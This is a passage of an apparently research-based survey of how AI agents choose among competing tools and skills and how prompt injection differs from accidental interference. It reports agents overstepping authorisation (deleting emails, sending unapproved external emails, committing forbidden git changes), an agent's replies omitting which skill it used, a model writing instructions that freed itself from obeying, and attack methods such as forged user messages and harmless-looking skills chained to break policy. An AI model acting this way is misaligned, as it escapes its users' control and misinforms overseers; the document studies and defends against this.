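Microsoft's example uses Magentic-One, its multi-agent system, in which an orchestrator assigns work to agents that write code, run terminal commands, browse the web and read files. If a developer adds an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server, the orchestrator can use the website, the terminal or the MCP server for any job involving GitHub. Each would probably work if the agents used it throughout, but the three don't share state. If the browsing agent switches the website to another branch (a separate line of work on the code), the terminal's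 copy of the project stays on the old one. The terminal agent might then save a correct repair to the wrong branch, and the browsing agent would not find it on the right one. The agents could go through several more rounds of debugging code that was already correct. Permissions also differ, since authorising the MCP server doesn't log the user in to the website. Microsoft gave the example as an illustration and did not measure how often such confusion occurs.

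To survey the servers that people could connect, the researchers took servers from two public registries, launched them, and removed any that were empty, broken or duplicated, which left 1,470. A program then listed each server's tools and used GPT-4.1 to plan test calls. Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. At the time, OpenAI advised developers to aim for fewer than 20 tools.

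The researchers found name collisions among 775 tools. The most common name was "search", on 32 servers, and many others were near-synonyms such as "web_search" and "search_web". If a user connects two servers that both offer "search", the application has to distinguish them. OpenAI's library for building agents stops with an error, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name. A prefix helps only if the application uses it to decide which tool to run. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that Cursor added the server's name to each tool but, when two tools had the same original name, always ran the one listed first. It did so even if the model had chosen the other, so a better model would not have fixed the problem.

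Tools can also interfere with each other through what they return. Half of the tools that Microsoft's program called successfully returned 98 tokens or fewer, but sixteen exceeded 128,000 tokens, and one returned an average of 557,766, more than GPT-5's context window of 400,000. MCP has a flag for marking errors, but GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of the 5,983 results without the flag (59%) as describing errors. One academic search tool returned the message "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." An agent that treats such a message as a normal result may carry the mistake into its next steps. Users would probably see a lower error rate, because many servers need a login that the survey's program didn't have.

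Microsoft examined the servers one at a time, so it counted opportunities for interference, not actual cases. Two tools named "search" do no harm to each other until someone connects both. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) gives a reason to expect less overlap than the names suggest. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and managed to run 195 of them. Only 2.8% of their tools had nearly duplicate descriptions, and none of the duplicates were between servers by different authors. But users don't connect servers at random, and someone who does a lot of web research is likely to connect several search tools.

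### Two skills for the same job

*One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) directly measures competition between skills, examining what users lose when a second skill for the same job is available alongside the one they installed. In one case, a project skill named "checkpoint" has the agent save a note about unfinished work and forbids any change to the state of git, the program that records versions of the code. With only this skill installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the note and committed nothing. When the researchers added another skill for the same job, the model used that one and committed the work. It completed the task both times, and its reply after the forbidden commit did not name the skill it had used.

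To find realistic pairs, Yan and colleagues reconstructed which skills Claude Code would load in 20,947 public code repositories. For each installed skill, they searched for others with similar descriptions, both in the same project and by other authors, and found 822,109 candidate pairs. They used GPT-6 Astra to classify a stratified random sample of 3,754 pairs, and it labelled 1,639 as doing the same job. Its labels agreed with those of two human raters at 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is acceptable but not high. Some skills did the same job even though their descriptions were not very similar, so Afsar's result of zero may also leave out some competing tools.

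From this sample, Yan and colleagues estimate that 23.5% of installed skills already share a project with another skill for the same job. This overlap may be unintentional, since the share was 37% in projects that had copied a whole collection of skills and 19% elsewhere.

They then defined what a skill contributes by its *core functions*, which are requirements that the skill's text states, that a competent model would usually not meet without the skill, and that somebody can check in the result. GPT-6 Astra extracted them from each skill separately before any test began. The *fidelity* of a run is the share of the first three core functions applicable to the task that the run fulfils. A core function is *exclusive* if the competing skill doesn't require the same behaviour, and 73% of the core functions in the experiment were exclusive. In the hiring assistant, the company's screening skill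 might require a quotation from the résumé to justify every score. A vendor's screening skill would also produce a score, so the task would look complete, but the quotations would be missing.

The experiment used 312 pairs that could run without internet services and had enough core functions to measure. For each pair, the researchers wrote one request that named no skill and ran it in four setups: the installed skill alone, the similar skill alone, both together, and the installed skill with an unrelated one. The last setup separates the effect of a competitor from the effect of a longer list of skills. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 each ran every request once per setup. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent invoked a skill or opened its files.

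| Skills available | Used the installed skill | Used only the other skill | Used neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed skill alone | 70% | – | 30% |
| Installed and similar skill | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Installed and unrelated skill | 64% | 0.1% | 36% |

The similar skill reduced the use of the installed one by 19.9 percentage points, and the unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9. *One Skill Takes Over* found a similar contrast. Task completion rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Fidelity fell by 2.6 points, and by 5.6 points on the exclusive core functions, but did not change on the shared ones.

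The 2.6-point loss in fidelity is small beside the 19.9-point drop in use, but the installed skill had made only a modest difference. Fidelity was 57.3% with that skill alone and 46.3% with the similar skill alone, so even a complete replacement would lower fidelity by only 11 points. Averages are also a poor guide to cases like the forbidden commit, where a single breach may matter more to the team than several lost formatting rules.

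Yan and colleagues divide the lost fidelity by what the agent did. They call it *substitution* when the agent used the similar skill instead of the installed one, and *interference* only when it used the installed skill and the result still changed. Substitution accounted for 36% of the loss, interference for 20%, and runs that used neither skill for 45%. It is hard to say how much of that 45% comes from competition, because an unrelated skill raised the share of runs that used neither almost as much as the similar skill did, but hardly changed fidelity.

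The user would rarely find out about the substitution. In the 113 substituted runs, the agent's final reply named the skill it had used once (0.9%) and never mentioned that another suitable skill existed.

To check whether the effect also occurred outside Claude Code, the researchers ran 193 pairs on OpenAI's Codex with three of its models. Use of the installed skill fell by 18.2 points, compared with 20.1 on Claude Code for the same pairs. Fidelity on the first three exclusive core functions fell by 3.4 points, compared with 4.6. Task completion again did not drop.

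### Where the user installs a skill

Sometimes the application chooses between competing skills before the model can. In Claude Code, a project skill is available to everyone who works on the project, while a personal skill is available to one developer in every project. If the two have the same name, the personal skill replaces the project skill in the list. In Gemini CLI, the project skill overrides the personal one, and Codex lists both. A team that relies on a project skill to enforce a rule therefore can't be sure that every member's agent will follow the rule.

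Yan and colleagues tested 81 pairs with matching names. When the similar skill was in the personal directory, use of the project skill fell by 35.0 points. The agents still found and read the hidden project skill's files in 29.2% of runs, so its use didn't fall to zero. When the similar skill came in a plugin, Claude Code listed both, with a prefix on the plugin's name, and the agents used the plugin's skill in only 2.9% of runs.

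When Yan and colleagues reversed the order of the two skills in the list, use of the installed one changed by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Blankenstein and colleagues had found large effects of position, but in older models choosing among tools. Because the two studies differed in both the models and the kind of choice, the newer result doesn't show which difference made position matter less.

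The experiment probably made the choice easier than it is in ordinary use, because the researchers raised Claude Code's limit on the total length of its skill list so that the model could compare the two descriptions. Under the normal limit, 95.8% of the lists shown to Opus 5 with both skills installed would have been missing at least one of those descriptions. With the default setting, the model may therefore choose partly by name.

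### Blocking the first read

In 97% of the runs that opened the similar skill first, the agent did so before changing any file. For 79 combinations of pair and model, two nearly identical runs opened different skills first, and the run that began with the similar skill scored 9.4 points lower on the core functions exclusive to the installed skill. The loss was 22.1 points for Haiku 4.5. Opus 5 showed no loss, perhaps because it often read both skills.

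That comparison doesn't prove that the first read caused the loss, because the agents chose which skill to open. Yan and colleagues therefore tested a *hook*, a small program that runs before each of the agent's tool calls. If the agent tried to open the similar skill before the installed one, the hook blocked the attempt and returned a message to use the installed skill, which didn't mention any core function. They repeated the 187 combinations of pair and model in which the agent had previously opened the similar skill first, with and without the hook.

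The model switched to the installed skill after 96% of the blocked attempts. Fidelity on the exclusive core functions rose by 9.1 points across all runs, and by 17.8 points where the agent had tried to open the similar skill in both versions. Task completion did not change significantly. This is good evidence that changing which skill the agent reads first changes the result. But someone has to decide beforehand which skill the hook should favor, and the hook can't help an agent that opens no skill.

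### Relevant skills in a large library

Agents open no skill much more often as the skill library grows. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, October 2026) tested this on 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies each task with the skills it needs. The study kept each task and its skills fixed and added between 10 and 1,000 irrelevant skills from a public marketplace. Three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted each task three times.

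The main measure is *recall*, the share of the needed skills that the agent opens. If a task needs four skills and the agent opens one of them, recall is 25%. In a separate test, the same models received the same lists and had to choose the relevant skills without doing the task.

| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills opened during the task | Runs that opened no skill | Needed skills chosen when choosing was the only job | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
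|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 98.4% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 91.5% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 88.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 73.9% | 38.6% |

With 1,000 irrelevant skills available, the models identified 73.9% of the needed skills when selection was their only task, but opened only 27.4% while working. Recall on the selection task had fallen from 98.4%, but recall during work fell further, and the gap between the two grew from about 25 points to more than 46. Choosing the wrong skills explains little of this, because agents opened an irrelevant skill in only about 7% of runs, even with 1,000 available. Three commercial models showed the same pattern on 37 tasks. Recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4.

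The content of the irrelevant skills lowers recall more than the length they add to the context. On ten of the tasks, Liu and colleagues masked the names, descriptions and file locations of the 1,000 irrelevant skills with placeholders of about the same length. Recall rose from 18.6% to 63.9%, close to the 73.5% that the models reached with no irrelevant skills. In a smaller test, masking the descriptions alone raised recall about as much. Masking only the names and locations, which the agent needs to open a skill, raised recall to just 51.7%, so the descriptions seem to have distracted the models even when they could not easily open the skills.

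Having to solve a task also seems to interfere with choosing skills for it. On the same ten tasks, the agent's first response included 70.6% of the needed skills when it only had to choose them, but 39.9% when the instructions told it to consider skills first and then solve the task. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills, opened only one and failed the task.

A separate selection step helped. One call chose up to five skills, and a second call received only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the agent opened 62.0% of the needed skills and solved 51.6% of the tasks. It also used about 550,000 tokens per run, compared with nearly two million, but it can't later open a skill that the first call left out.

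*Skill-Use* (2026) found the same kind of failure in much smaller libraries. Going from one skill to ten lowered the share of correct choices, mostly because the agents opened no skill, and increasing the number to 30 changed little. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), accuracy stayed above 90% with up to about 20 skills and fell to about 20% with 200. Liu and colleagues measured 73.9% with 1,000 skills, so the number of skills alone does not determine when a library is too large. The models and the similarity of the skills probably matter at least as much.

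### Why pass-or-fail benchmarks miss the loss

Most skill benchmarks check only whether the agent completed the task. Competing skills do the same job, so either can usually complete it. Yan and colleagues point out that the more likely two skills are to conflict, the less the conflict affects such a score. They cite a software engineering benchmark in which 39 of 49 skills did not raise the pass rate. Losing one of those skills can't be expected to lower the rate, even if the skill contains the team's safety rules.

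Many evaluations also install only the skills that a task needs, so the skills never compete. According to *SkillCoach* (2026), these evaluations mainly test whether an agent can follow a skill it is given. The hiring assistant's developer could test each skill this way and find no fault, but the application could still use the wrong one.

Capable models can often solve a task without the missing skill, which hides the problem. In the test by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 lost more than half its recall, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. The standard for success is also low, because a task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

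A pass rate is more informative when compared with the rate without skills. The three open-weight models solved an average of 29.2% of the tasks without skills and 51.6% with the right ones, a gain of 22.4 points. With 100 irrelevant skills present, the gain was still about 20 points, although recall had fallen by more than a quarter. With 1,000, the gain was 9.4 points, a drop of 58% that nearly matches the 63% fall in recall. The pass rate therefore showed little of the problem at first, and it understated the problem because the models could already do many of the tasks without skills.

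The loss is easier to see when every skill tested is known to help. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, kept only combinations of task and model in which the skills raised the pass rate by at least four points. Expanding the library to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 points. Haiku 4.5 opened no skill in 65.9% of runs, while Sonnet 4.6 rarely failed to open one but opened at least one wrong skill in 14% of runs. On a task about counting coins in a video game, the agents always chose a skill for extracting video frames, which superficially matched the request better than the skills that helped.

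Song and Wei attribute about two thirds of the 21 points to poor selection and the rest to the longer context, whose effect they call small. Their data don't establish this, because the 95% interval for the effect of context runs from a 13-point gain to a 25-point loss. For Sonnet 4.6 alone, context had a larger estimated effect than selection.

A low pass rate can have causes other than competition. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents searched a collection of 34,000 real skills, and in the hardest settings they did little better than with no skills. Some of those settings contained no skill made for the task, so even perfect selection might not have helped much.

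Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, recommends separately measuring which skills the agent could see, which it loaded, whether it followed them, and how the task ended. Recording which skills the agent loaded is easy and would have exposed most of the failures that Liu and colleagues found. But it isn't sufficient, because a skill's description can affect a run even if the agent never opens the skill. A developer also can't learn a skill's value by comparing the runs that loaded it with the runs that didn't. The agent decides when to load a skill and may do so mainly on harder tasks, which would make a useful skill look harmful.

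## Telling an attack from an accident

Suppose the hiring assistant's engineer finds the sentence that raised an applicant's score from 3 to 4. She still has to decide whether anybody intended that effect. If it was deliberate, she should look for other attempts and expect that person to try again. If it was an accident, she can reword the sentence and check that ordinary applicants get the right scores. By definition, only prompt injection has an adversary, but the engineer may have just the text and the score to judge whether there was one.

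### Four possible criteria

That definition relies on a person's intent, which often leaves no trace in the text. An applicant who downloads a résumé template with a hidden line in it submits the same file as an applicant who typed the line. A deliberate attack also isn't always a prompt injection. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack in which Claude Code unpacked an archive and ran a program that loaded a malicious file from the archive. Willison first treated this as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic case, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker.

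*Authorship* is easier to establish if the application records it. Knowing the author narrows the possibilities but doesn't prove whether the interference was deliberate. A recruiter who is authorised to edit the rubric may change it to help a friend, and an outsider may write something harmful without knowing that a model will read it. The author can also be the model itself. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that a model in training, while summarising its work to free space in its context window, had added instructions releasing itself from any duty to obey. Willison calls this a self-generated prompt injection. OpenAI observed no change in the model's behaviour afterwards and described such cases as extremely rare.

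A third criterion is *authorisation*, meaning whether the user or developer permitted what the agent did. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user who asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent archives and deletes some itself. They were all unimportant, so she has lost nothing, but she had asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues used 44 documented cases of this kind to build 286 tasks, each with an instruction, a test of completion and a list of actions outside the user's permission. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, so a benchmark that counts only harm misses many of these failures. But authorisation doesn't separate attacks from accidents. The communications department's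 sentence about warmth accidentally changed applicants' scores, which nobody had given the department permission to do.

The remaining criterion is *adaptation*. A person whose planted text fails can revise it, whereas a badly worded tone module won't change in response to a new filter. This difference appears only over time, and many attackers never revise anything. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were crude copies of known templates. Honest people also adapt their text to models, as when a developer keeps rewriting a tool description until models choose the tool more often.

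Of the four, authorisation is the best test of whether something went wrong, and intent determines whether to expect an opponent. Authorship and adaptation are mainly evidence about intent.

### Average case and worst case

Intent matters for testing because it determines which failure rate to measure. Let f be 1 if the agent does something unauthorised and 0 if it doesn't. For accidents, the relevant rate is the average over the inputs *x* that ordinary use produces:

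R(accident) = Eₓ[ f(x) ]

An attacker can choose part of the input. The relevant rate is then the highest one that any text *a* within the attacker's reach can achieve:

R(attack) = maxₐ Eₓ[ f(x, a) ]

Suppose an odd phrase makes the hiring assistant award a 5, and one résumé in 10,000 contains it by accident. A test on 1,000 ordinary résumés would probably miss this fault. But any applicant who learns the phrase can get a 5 by adding it to their résumé.

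Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, measured how far apart the two rates can be. They gave an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 user requests that did not authorise sending anything, such as asking for a summary. The emails it read falsely implied that it already had permission to reply. With a fixed set of such emails, the assistant sent a reply in one of the 150 sampled scenarios (0.67%).

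They then had a second model write the emails and revise them using a judge's feedback, in three separate attempts of up to 15 rounds each. This succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked on other models without revision, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Feedback accounts for only part of the increase. The attacking model's first email already succeeded in 61.4% of cases, because its instructions described the kinds of claim that the assistant was most likely to trust. An attacker who knows the target can therefore do much better than a fixed list, even with a single try.

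Developers can also search for worst cases when they have no attacker in mind. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes AutoElicit, a method that varies harmless instructions to an agent that operates a computer, using the results of each run to choose the next variation, until the agent does something harmful. Such a search can show that a fault exists, but not how often users will encounter it. It is most useful where a single failure, such as a deleted database, would do too much damage for developers to wait for it to happen.

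Zhang and colleagues found that, on matched tasks, agents exceeded their authorisation more often under ordinary pressures in their instructions or surroundings (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). This doesn't show that accidents are the greater danger, because nobody revised the injections after a failure. The 17.6% is therefore an average over fixed texts rather than a worst case.

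### Instructions that nobody planted

In June 2024 someone built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of a program called LLM. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. In *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, Willison (2024), who wrote LLM, traced the reply to the program's release notes. He had included an example there in which a user tells a model to pretend to be a gerbil and then asks it about snacks.

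The chatbot used *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and combines them with the question in one prompt. Its search ranked passages by similarity of meaning, so it always returned some, even when none were relevant. The closest match in the documentation to a question about the meaning of life was apparently an example of a gerbil talking about its love of snacks. The model followed the example as if it were an instruction.

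The model treated text from a document as an instruction, which is the same failure as in indirect prompt injection. But Willison wrote the example for human readers and was not trying to attack a chatbot. It is also not a clear case of one prompt module interfering with another, because release notes are not instructions to the model. The result here was funny, but a manual that shows a command for deleting files could cause real damage in the same way.

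*Agentic AI Security*, a survey of threats to agents by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), uses the term *non-intentional prompt injection* for harmful effects that arise without an adversary. Its examples are an ambiguous or badly worded question that overrides the system's instructions, and a long conversation that gradually changes how the agent behaves. The definition also fits a document that contains an instruction nobody meant as an attack, so the term covers at least three different problems. The survey recommends more robust handling of ambiguous input for accidents, and active measures, such as monitoring tool use, for deliberate attacks.

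Practitioners' definitions can be just as broad. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of security risks in LLM applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection occurs when input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The gerbil counts as an injection under this definition. A broad definition suits a team that wants to prevent every kind of bad outcome, but it makes incident counts hard to interpret, because a rise might be due to more attacks or to more careless documentation.

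The distinction also affects which repair is good enough. If the chatbot had discarded passages below some minimum similarity to the question, the gerbil passage would probably never have reached the model, and the developer could reasonably have stopped there. The same repair would do little against an attacker, who can write a passage to match the questions users are likely to ask.

### Skills that break a policy together

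In the gerbil's case there was at least an instruction to find. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoSA*, studied failures in which every text looks acceptable by itself. They define a *conflict of skills* as a policy violation in which one skill reuses what another produced, although each skill has passed a security check of its instructions, scripts and other files. From test runs with publicly available skills, they identified four mechanisms:

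- **Lost restrictions.** Information passes through several skills, and the limits on its use don't travel with it.
- **A new connection.** One skill converts restricted material into a format that another skill can accept and send out.
- **Advice treated as approval.** A score or recommendation becomes the justification for an action that needed separate permission.
- **A change of target.** Permission or evidence that applied to one action, record or recipient gets used for another.

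One of their recruiting cases closely resembles the hiring assistant. One skill assesses how well a candidate fits a role, a second recommends the next step, and a third can change the candidate's stage in the company's tracking system. The second skill recommended a final interview, and the agent moved the candidate to that stage based only on that recommendation, although the system recorded no valid authorisation for the change. In another case, the agent sent an outside partner a report compiled from internal material, along with review conclusions and an exception to the candidate's pay band.

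Zheng and colleagues tested whether the combination of skills was responsible by running 60 requests with all the skills involved and again with only one of them. The runs with all the skills violated the policy in 41 cases, and the runs with a single skill did so in 5. The agent completed 55 tasks under each condition.

This is good evidence that the violations depended on which skills were available, but weaker evidence that the skills conflicted with each other. An agent without the skill that updates the tracking system has fewer ways to make an unauthorised update, whatever the other skills do. The requests also named the skills or steps to use. For the final interview, the request was to synchronise the candidate's stage, so at least part of the conflict was between the request and the policy.

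### Adding two or three harmless-looking skills

In the main experiment, the agent chose which skills to use. The 288 tasks covered recruiting, finance, IT and general business, and the requests mentioned no skills and suggested nothing improper. Five models ran each task in each of three agent programs, once with an existing collection of 49 to 73 skills and then once with two or three more added. The researchers, acting as the attacker, designed the new skills to exploit the four mechanisms. Each new skill had to pass the same security check and have a plausible business purpose.

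The violation rate rose from 35.02% of runs to 58.45%. It rose for every combination of model and agent program, though less for GPT-5.6, from about 21% to 32%. In OpenClaw, the rate was 31.94% before skills were added. It was 26.39% after adding the same number of ordinary skills at random, 43.40% after adding a random choice of the attacker's candidates, and 54.24% after adding the attacker's own selection. The increase therefore seems to come from what the new skills do rather than the size of the collection, though each random condition used only one draw of skills.

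No text in this attack contains a malicious instruction. A scanner that looks for risks across skills gave the same number of serious warnings before and after the skills were added. Recording which skills the agent opened helps find poor selection, but it would not have helped much here. Across 180 groups of runs, the share of runs that opened an added skill had a correlation of only 0.058 with the rise in violations. An honest developer could have written the same skills, so an investigator who found one could not tell from the file whether it was part of an attack.

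The first figure, 35.02%, is how often agents broke the policies before any attacker was involved. It includes every violation, whatever its cause, so it is not the rate of accidental interference between skills. Zheng and colleagues looked for a link between skills only in runs that violated a policy after the additions but not before. They did not trace the 1,513 original violations, and the main experiment had no condition with a single skill or none. In some of those violations, agents may simply have done more than their users allowed. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, and single skills violated the policy in 5 of the 60 controlled requests. Neither rate can be subtracted from 35.02%, because the tasks were different.

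When each run is compared with its partner, 1,162 went from compliant to violating and 150 went the other way, a net rise of 1,012. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance, since each run happened only once. GPT-5 then checked the 1,162 newly violating runs for a chain of reuse that involved an added skill, and found one in every run. This test may be too easy to pass, particularly if GPT-5 had to propose the explanation itself.

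### A guard that ignores motive

Zheng and colleagues also built a guard that works without determining whether there is an attack. It runs whenever the agent is about to send information out, change a stored record or execute code. It checks whether the information may go to that recipient for that purpose, and whether there is an approval for that exact action and target. Fixed rules handle explicit conditions, and GPT-5 interprets ambiguous wording. If either check fails or remains unresolved, the guard blocks the action, requests confirmation or reports an error. Such checks draw on information-flow control, which a later section explains.

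On the recruiting tasks in OpenClaw, with the attacker's skills installed, the guard reduced violations from 235 of 360 runs (65.28%) to 24 (6.67%). On similar tasks where the agent did have the necessary permission, the completion rate fell only slightly, from 66.67% to 65.00%, and the guard wrongly blocked something in 12 of 360 runs.

Blocking explains only part of the improvement. The guard correctly blocked a risky action in 115 runs and missed one in 24. In the other 221, the agent produced no effective risky action. Violations fell by 211, so at least 96 of them disappeared for some other reason. With Qwen3.6, violations fell from 40 to none, although the guard made valid blocks in only two runs. When an agent produced a risky action, the guard stopped it in 83% of runs, which is a better estimate of its strength than the fall in violations from 65% to 7%. The attacker's skills also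 stayed the same after the guard was introduced, so the test doesn't measure how it would perform against an adaptive attack.

### Permission that spreads to another request

Permission for one request can also spread to another in the same email, with no attacker and no skills involved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague asks an assistant for two things at once. In one, a company's chief lawyer has told the assistant that it may log status updates and schedule internal meetings when the paralegals ask. A paralegal forwards an email from an outside law firm and asks the assistant to update the status of a patent matter and tell the outside lawyers that the company accepts a contract clause. The status update is routine, but accepting the clause could commit the company to legal terms that its chief lawyer hasn't approved.

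The agents nearly always completed the first request. Without an explicit limit, they sometimes also sent the unapproved external email. GPT-5.2 did so in 65 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34, and Sonnet 4.6 in 6. The paralegal who sent the message was only trying to save time, so a defence that looks for hostile text would find none. The assistant was also supposed to act on this colleague's requests.

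When the lawyer added that anything going outside the company needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending the emails, and GPT-5.2 sent them in 12% of scenarios. Some of this improvement may come from a clearer task. Permission to log updates doesn't mention external email, and people could disagree about whether a helpful assistant should pass on a short answer. The lawyer's explicit limit leaves much less room for disagreement.

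A related experiment used 300 scenarios in which the user lets the agent handle certain requests from a colleague, who later asks for something that permission doesn't cover. For both experiments, the table shows the share of scenarios in which the agent overstepped.

| Model | Unapproved external email, no stated limit | Unapproved external email, stated limit | Request beyond the permission, no history | Request beyond the permission, after earlier permitted requests |
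|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% | 36.2% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 32.2% | 24.2% |

A run of permitted requests made all three models more careful, presumably because the earlier requests showed what the user had in mind. These scenarios had been generated on the expectation that such a run would make an agent overconfident. The agents still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they had not become reluctant to act. Some of the supposed violations were mild, however. In one scenario, a colleague who may create tasks and change their status asks the agent to mark a task as high priority.

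Stating a limit also works for coding agents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless jobs where they could do too much, such as deleting the only copy of some passwords while tidying a folder. In paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% when the request didn't spell out what it was allowed to do, and in none when it did. The rate also depended on the application. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive agents.

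*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that statements of the authorised scope helped every model tested to catch more unauthorised actions. Agents given these statements proposed no out-of-scope commands. But the researchers derived the statements from the correct answers, which made the statements complete. A real user has to think of the limits beforehand, and incomplete or mistaken statements remain untested.

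An explicit limit may also help against attackers. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison reported in June 2026 that about 6,000 attempts had failed. The assistant's instructions prohibited it from disclosing credentials, running commands, changing its own files or sending data out based on an email. The contest had no version without those rules, so the model's training may explain the result. A request to reveal a password is also much more suspicious than a request to confirm a meeting.

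### Injection as a breach of contextual norms

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian unify these cases using *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. The theory holds that information is neither private nor public in itself, and that the norms of the setting determine whether it may pass from one party to another. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe each flow of information: the sender, the receiver, the subject whose information or interests are involved, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, the condition that permits the flow.

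Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory of contextual integrity from disclosing information to taking actions. An agent should ask who made a request, who will receive the result, whose interests it affects, what it involves and what authority permits it. An attacker can falsify the answer to any of these questions, for example by forging a message from the user or inventing a company policy that permits the request. Alternatively, the attacker can leave the facts unchanged and argue that the action is appropriate, perhaps because a client is waiting. This second kind of attack rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded in 79.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.2, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this figure with caution because the attacking model often broke its rules and invented permissions.

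Separating instructions from data isn't always enough. Suppose someone emails a request for a travel refund and writes that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval is a statement rather than an instruction, but the refund decision depends on whether it is true. A defence that prevents anything in an email from influencing an action would also ignore a genuine approval.

One test of existing defences used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the sender claims that the assistant already has permission to reply, and in the other the sender merely invites a reply. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector of injected instructions, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector might learn to do better, since the claim of permission is in the text, but even one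 that recognised every such claim would have to guess which ones were true.

Surprisingly, Meta-SecAlign, which was trained to ignore simulated injections, sent unrequested replies to more of the same emails than the ordinary Llama model did. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, the ordinary model replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed permission and 49.8% of the ones that did not, while Meta-SecAlign replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim therefore made little difference to either model. The system prompt probably contributed to the unrequested replies, because it told the assistant to act independently when appropriate and never to ask the user whether to send. On another set of emails with more conventional injections, neither model sent anything, but Meta-SecAlign warned the user about 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model.

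Contextual integrity is better at identifying a wrong action than at identifying an attack. In the hiring assistant, only the recruiters have authority over how the company scores applicants. The line in the résumé violates that norm, and so does the sentence in the tone module, since the communications officer has authority over emails, not scores. The five parameters show what went wrong in each case, but not whether anybody intended it. Using them also depends on agreement about the norms, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that reasonable people and different cultures disagree about them.

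### The two-state proof

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this sort without blocking some legitimate requests. Their proof considers two possible states of the world. In one, w⁺, an action is appropriate. In the other, w⁻, an attacker has made the situation look the same, and the action is not appropriate. Let O(w) be everything the agent has to go on, including its instructions, the conversation, its memory and the results of any checks. The proof assumes that

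O(w⁺) = O(w⁻) = o

The agent's policy can depend only on *o*, so the agent acts with the same probability, *p*, in both states. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

Suppose the hiring assistant receives 100 emails announcing that a manager has approved an interview, one of them forged, and it cannot tell which. If it acts on 90% of them at random, the forgery has a 90% chance of succeeding, and the assistant blocks about ten of the 99 genuine approvals. If it acts on none, it stops the forgery but blocks all 99 genuine approvals. Acting on every email does less harm on average as long as a successful forgery is less than 99 times as harmful as a blocked approval. That threshold can fall quickly, because attackers who discover that the assistant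 always acts will send more forgeries.

The mathematics is sound and isn't specific to language models. A human secretary with the same emails and no telephone would face the same trade-off, and so would a more capable model. But the argument holds only if the two situations really are identical.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem does not establish that such pairs exist in any particular application. If the hiring assistant can look up the manager's approval in the company's tracking system, it will find a record matching the genuine email but not the forged one. Its observations then differ, so the theorem no longer applies to that pair. A verified signature from the sender could have the same effect. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect indistinguishable pairs to become more common as agents act more independently, because any set of checks covers only some of the claims an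 attacker can make. This prediction is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

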